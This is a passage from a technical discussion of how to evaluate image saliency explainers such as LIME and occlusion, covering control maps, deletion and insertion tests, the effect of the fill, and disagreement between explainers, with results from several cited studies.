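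*Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (Kenny, Delaney and Keane, 2023) comes close to this protocol and shows why the random map needs the same kind of regions as the explainer's map. Kenny and colleagues were building a system that explains a prediction by pointing to similar parts of training images. To choose its explainer, they compared two superpixel methods (LIME and one of their own), two kinds of activation map, and random maps, marking equally large areas with each. In ImageNet photographs, hiding the areas marked by the superpixel methods lowered the class score less than hiding those marked by random maps. They suspect that the superpixels preserved the object's outline, whereas the random maps hid smoother shapes that distorted it. Creating the random maps by shuffling scores among the same superpixels would have tested this.

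Their second experiment measured the outcome without an explainer. They hid the marked parts of the training images, fine-tuned the networks on what was left and measured test accuracy. For photographs of 200 bird species, accuracy was 45.9% after they hid the regions their superpixel method had marked and 61.6% after they hid random regions. On ImageNet, the figures were 65.7% and 68.4%. They left out LIME because explaining all of ImageNet with its default settings would have taken more than a year.

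Ground-truth maps are easiest to obtain when the experimenter has planted the evidence, as with a trigger. Another source is *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023), a set of synthetic images in which an experimenter can remove individual parts of a bird. Comparing the classifier's output with and without the beak gives the beak's effect without covering it with a grey patch. A person's outline of the object can't serve as a ground-truth map, because the classifier may be using the background.

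The outcome to measure depends on the procedure. For trigger removal, it is the share of images that get their correct label back. For test generation, it is the number of failures that people confirm as valid. For training, it is accuracy on images without the shortcut. Agreement between the new maps and a human mask is not an adequate measure, because in experiments by Dembinsky and colleagues it could improve much more than accuracy did.

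Running every explainer on the same images makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose LIME leads to 420 successful repairs out of 500 and occlusion to 400, with 40 images repaired only with LIME and 20 only with occlusion. The difference is 4 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.5 points if the analysis pairs the results by image, but about 2.4 points if it treats them as separate samples.

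### Reading the results

The two control maps put the results on a scale. If $Y_E$ is the outcome with explainer $E$, and $Y_{\text{random}}$ and $Y_{\text{truth}}$ are the outcomes with the control maps, the share of the possible benefit that the explainer delivers is

$$h_E = \frac{Y_E - Y_{\text{random}}}{Y_{\text{truth}} - Y_{\text{random}}}$$

Occlusion delivers 0.6 of the possible benefit and LIME 0.8 when the repair rates are 20% for random maps, 56% for occlusion, 68% for LIME and 80% for ground-truth maps. The measure is unreliable when the two controls, random and ground-truth maps, give similar repair rates, because it divides by the difference between them.

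| Result | Likely explanation | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| All maps, including random ones, do equally well | The procedure doesn't depend on the map | Run the procedure without a map |
| Occlusion and LIME both nearly match the ground truth | The maps' errors rarely reach the result | Try harder images |
| Occlusion and LIME do equally well, but far below the ground truth | They share an error, perhaps from the fill | Change the fill for both |
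| LIME does worse, but catches up with more masks | Sampling noise | Find the number of masks at which it levels off |
| One explainer stays behind with more passes | Systematic error | Swap the regions, the fill and the summary separately |
| An explainer does worse than random maps | Its errors point the procedure away from the evidence | Inspect the images where it fails |
| An explainer beats the ground truth | The "ground truth" isn't what the classifier uses, or the outcome favours the explainer | Check both on planted evidence |

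The first row is a real possibility for SS-CA, the augmentation method whose mixed fill Chen and colleagues never tried on random regions.

These explanations are still inferences, because two explainers differ in many ways at once. A more direct test is to damage the ground-truth map on purpose. In one run, the experimenter adds random noise to every score. In another, they lower the score of the right region by 0.10 in every image. If the noise barely changes the final result but the bias makes it much worse, more LIME masks won't help and the fill deserves attention. This test is a good one to run first because the maps need no forward passes beyond any used to produce the ground truth.

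### Deletion scores that use the explainer's own fill

If a deletion test hides pixels with the same fill as the explainer, it can favor a map that contains the explainer's error. Using the test to choose the map that guides the procedure would be easier, but it could therefore choose the wrong one. In the snow example, deleting the back snow first, following the biased map, lowers the class score from 0.90 to 0.65. Deleting the front snow first, following the correct map, lowers it only to 0.70 under this fill. A lower score counts as better, so the biased map wins.

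The test is completely circular if it hides one region at a time. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026), a study of electrical signals, includes a measure that correlates each window's score with how much the probability drops when only that window is occluded. An occlusion map made with the same windows and fill would score a perfect 1 by definition. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) objects more generally that such tests mainly measure how similar the explainer is to the test.

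In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) proved that the problem exists even for a linear model. Setting pixel $i$ to zero changes the output by $w_i x_i$, its weight times its value, which is what occlusion with a zero fill measures. Occlusion, RISE and integrated gradients are therefore optimal on a deletion test with a zero fill. If the test instead adds uniform noise to the pixels, gradient saliency and SmoothGrad become optimal for the same model.

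On ResNet50, Picard and colleagues also found that the ranking of explainers by deletion depended strongly on the fill. The insertion ranking was much more stable, but that stability came from a flaw in the measure. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of fill, and 80% of the score came from images unlike the network's training images, so explainers scored well mostly by quickly making the image look natural again.

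Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, measured how much the ranking of explainers varies with the test set-up. They combined five fills, four numbers of superpixels and two versions of ResNet50 into 40 test set-ups, and ranked gradient-based explainers, layer-wise relevance propagation and a random baseline on 100 photographs. Removing the most influential regions first gave 17 different rankings, and removing the least influential first gave 23. They point out that someone could promote a particular explainer by picking the set-up in which it did best.

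Part of the trouble is that a harsh fill leaves the first test little room. If random deletion already destroys the class score almost at once, even a perfect map can't do much better. The test that removes the least influential regions first has the opposite problem with a mild fill, because the score stays high whatever the map. Blücher and colleagues therefore subtract one area from the other:

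$$\text{SRG} = \text{AUC}_{\text{least first}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{most first}}$$

When the same fill is used throughout, this symmetric relevance gain equals the insertion score minus the deletion score, because adding regions from most to least important produces the same images as removing them from least to most important. The gain reduced the number of rankings to seven, and the remaining disagreements involved neighbouring, low-ranked explainers. Picard and colleagues tried more explainers and fills and found that the problem did not disappear entirely.

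The symmetric score also still tends to be higher when the explainer and the test use the same fill. When the test filled regions by simple inpainting from the surrounding pixels, Shapley values computed with the same fill scored 0.47, compared with 0.40 for Shapley values computed with the mean colour. Across four fills, the matching one was either the best or within 0.002 of it. Blücher and colleagues find this reassuring because even the mismatched score of 0.40 beat the best alternatives, layer-wise relevance propagation at 0.35 and a single-region removal method similar to occlusion at 0.33. That is fair when the difference between explainers is large. But changing only the fill shifted the score by 0.07, more than three times the gap between those two alternatives, so the fill could easily determine whether occlusion or LIME ranks higher when their scores are close.

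In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) train a network to produce maps that directly optimise insertion and deletion scores. They report better scores than other methods, as such training should achieve, so the maps' good results on other measures are more informative. For a guided procedure, the decisive test is still to swap the explainer and compare results on an independent outcome.

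### Why agreement between explainers is not enough

A user without ground truth might run several explainers and trust the regions they agree on. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one explainer, and 21 had often seen explainers disagree. In 86% of the responses to a separate study, practitioners either resolved disagreements by arbitrary rules, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve them.

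On images, Krishna and colleagues found that agreement depended on which explainers they compared. For ResNet-18, LIME agreed closely with KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from masked images, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of only 0.001. But LIME and KernelSHAP both fit a linear model to randomly masked images, and here they scored the same superpixels, while the gradient methods scored individual pixels. The high agreement between LIME and KernelSHAP is therefore little evidence about errors they share. Krishna and colleagues did not test occlusion.

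Their simplest measure is nevertheless useful before a swap. It is the share of the top $k$ regions that two explainers have in common:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{|\text{top}_k(E_1) \cap \text{top}_k(E_2)|}{k}$$

If a deterministic procedure acts only on the region an explainer ranks highest, swapping occlusion for LIME can't change the result for any photograph where both rank the same region highest. If that is true of 95% of the photographs, the success rate can differ by at most 5 percentage points, and the experimenter may decide that the full swap isn't worth running.

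A network can also be trained so that explainers agree about it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes the amount of disagreement between explainers an adjustable part of training. The maps for a network trained this way can match without being more faithful, so their agreement is no longer independent evidence of faithfulness.

Maps of different networks may also disagree because the networks really use different evidence. In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) trained models to predict how authentic people found 1,367 AI-generated images. They froze six pretrained networks and trained a small prediction module on each with ten random seeds. The two best models, based on Barlow Twins and DenseNet161, predicted the ratings about equally well, with correlations of 0.62 and 0.63, close to 80% of the maximum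 possible given the noise in the ratings.

Within each architecture, the maps were similar across seeds, with average correlations of 0.76 to 0.88 for LIME and 0.78 to 0.99 for Grad-CAM. Agreement between architectures was moderate for Grad-CAM, low for LIME and near zero on average for occlusion, except between the two closely related VGG networks. Some similarity across seeds is expected because the ten versions shared the same fixed network, but it still suggests that LIME's sampling noise isn't the main reason for the low agreement between architectures. Re Depaolini and Hasson couldn't compare occlusion maps across seeds because this would have taken about two hours of computation per image.

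The study also compared LIME and occlusion on a combined model that averaged all 60 versions. LIME's surrogate fitted this model fairly well, with an $R^2$ of about 0.6 to 0.7, but its maps correlated with the occlusion maps at only about 0.5 to 0.6. Some of the disagreement between the maps may arise because LIME filled hidden regions with the image's mean colour, while occlusion set them to zero.

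A guided procedure therefore can't safely use maps from another network just because the two networks make similar predictions. If the "wolf" score depends on snow in one network and on the animal's ears in the other, both maps may be faithful, but deleting the snow will affect only the first network's score. For the same reason, the result of an explainer swap on ResNet-50 may not hold for a vision transformer, so the experimenter should repeat the swap on each architecture the procedure will use.
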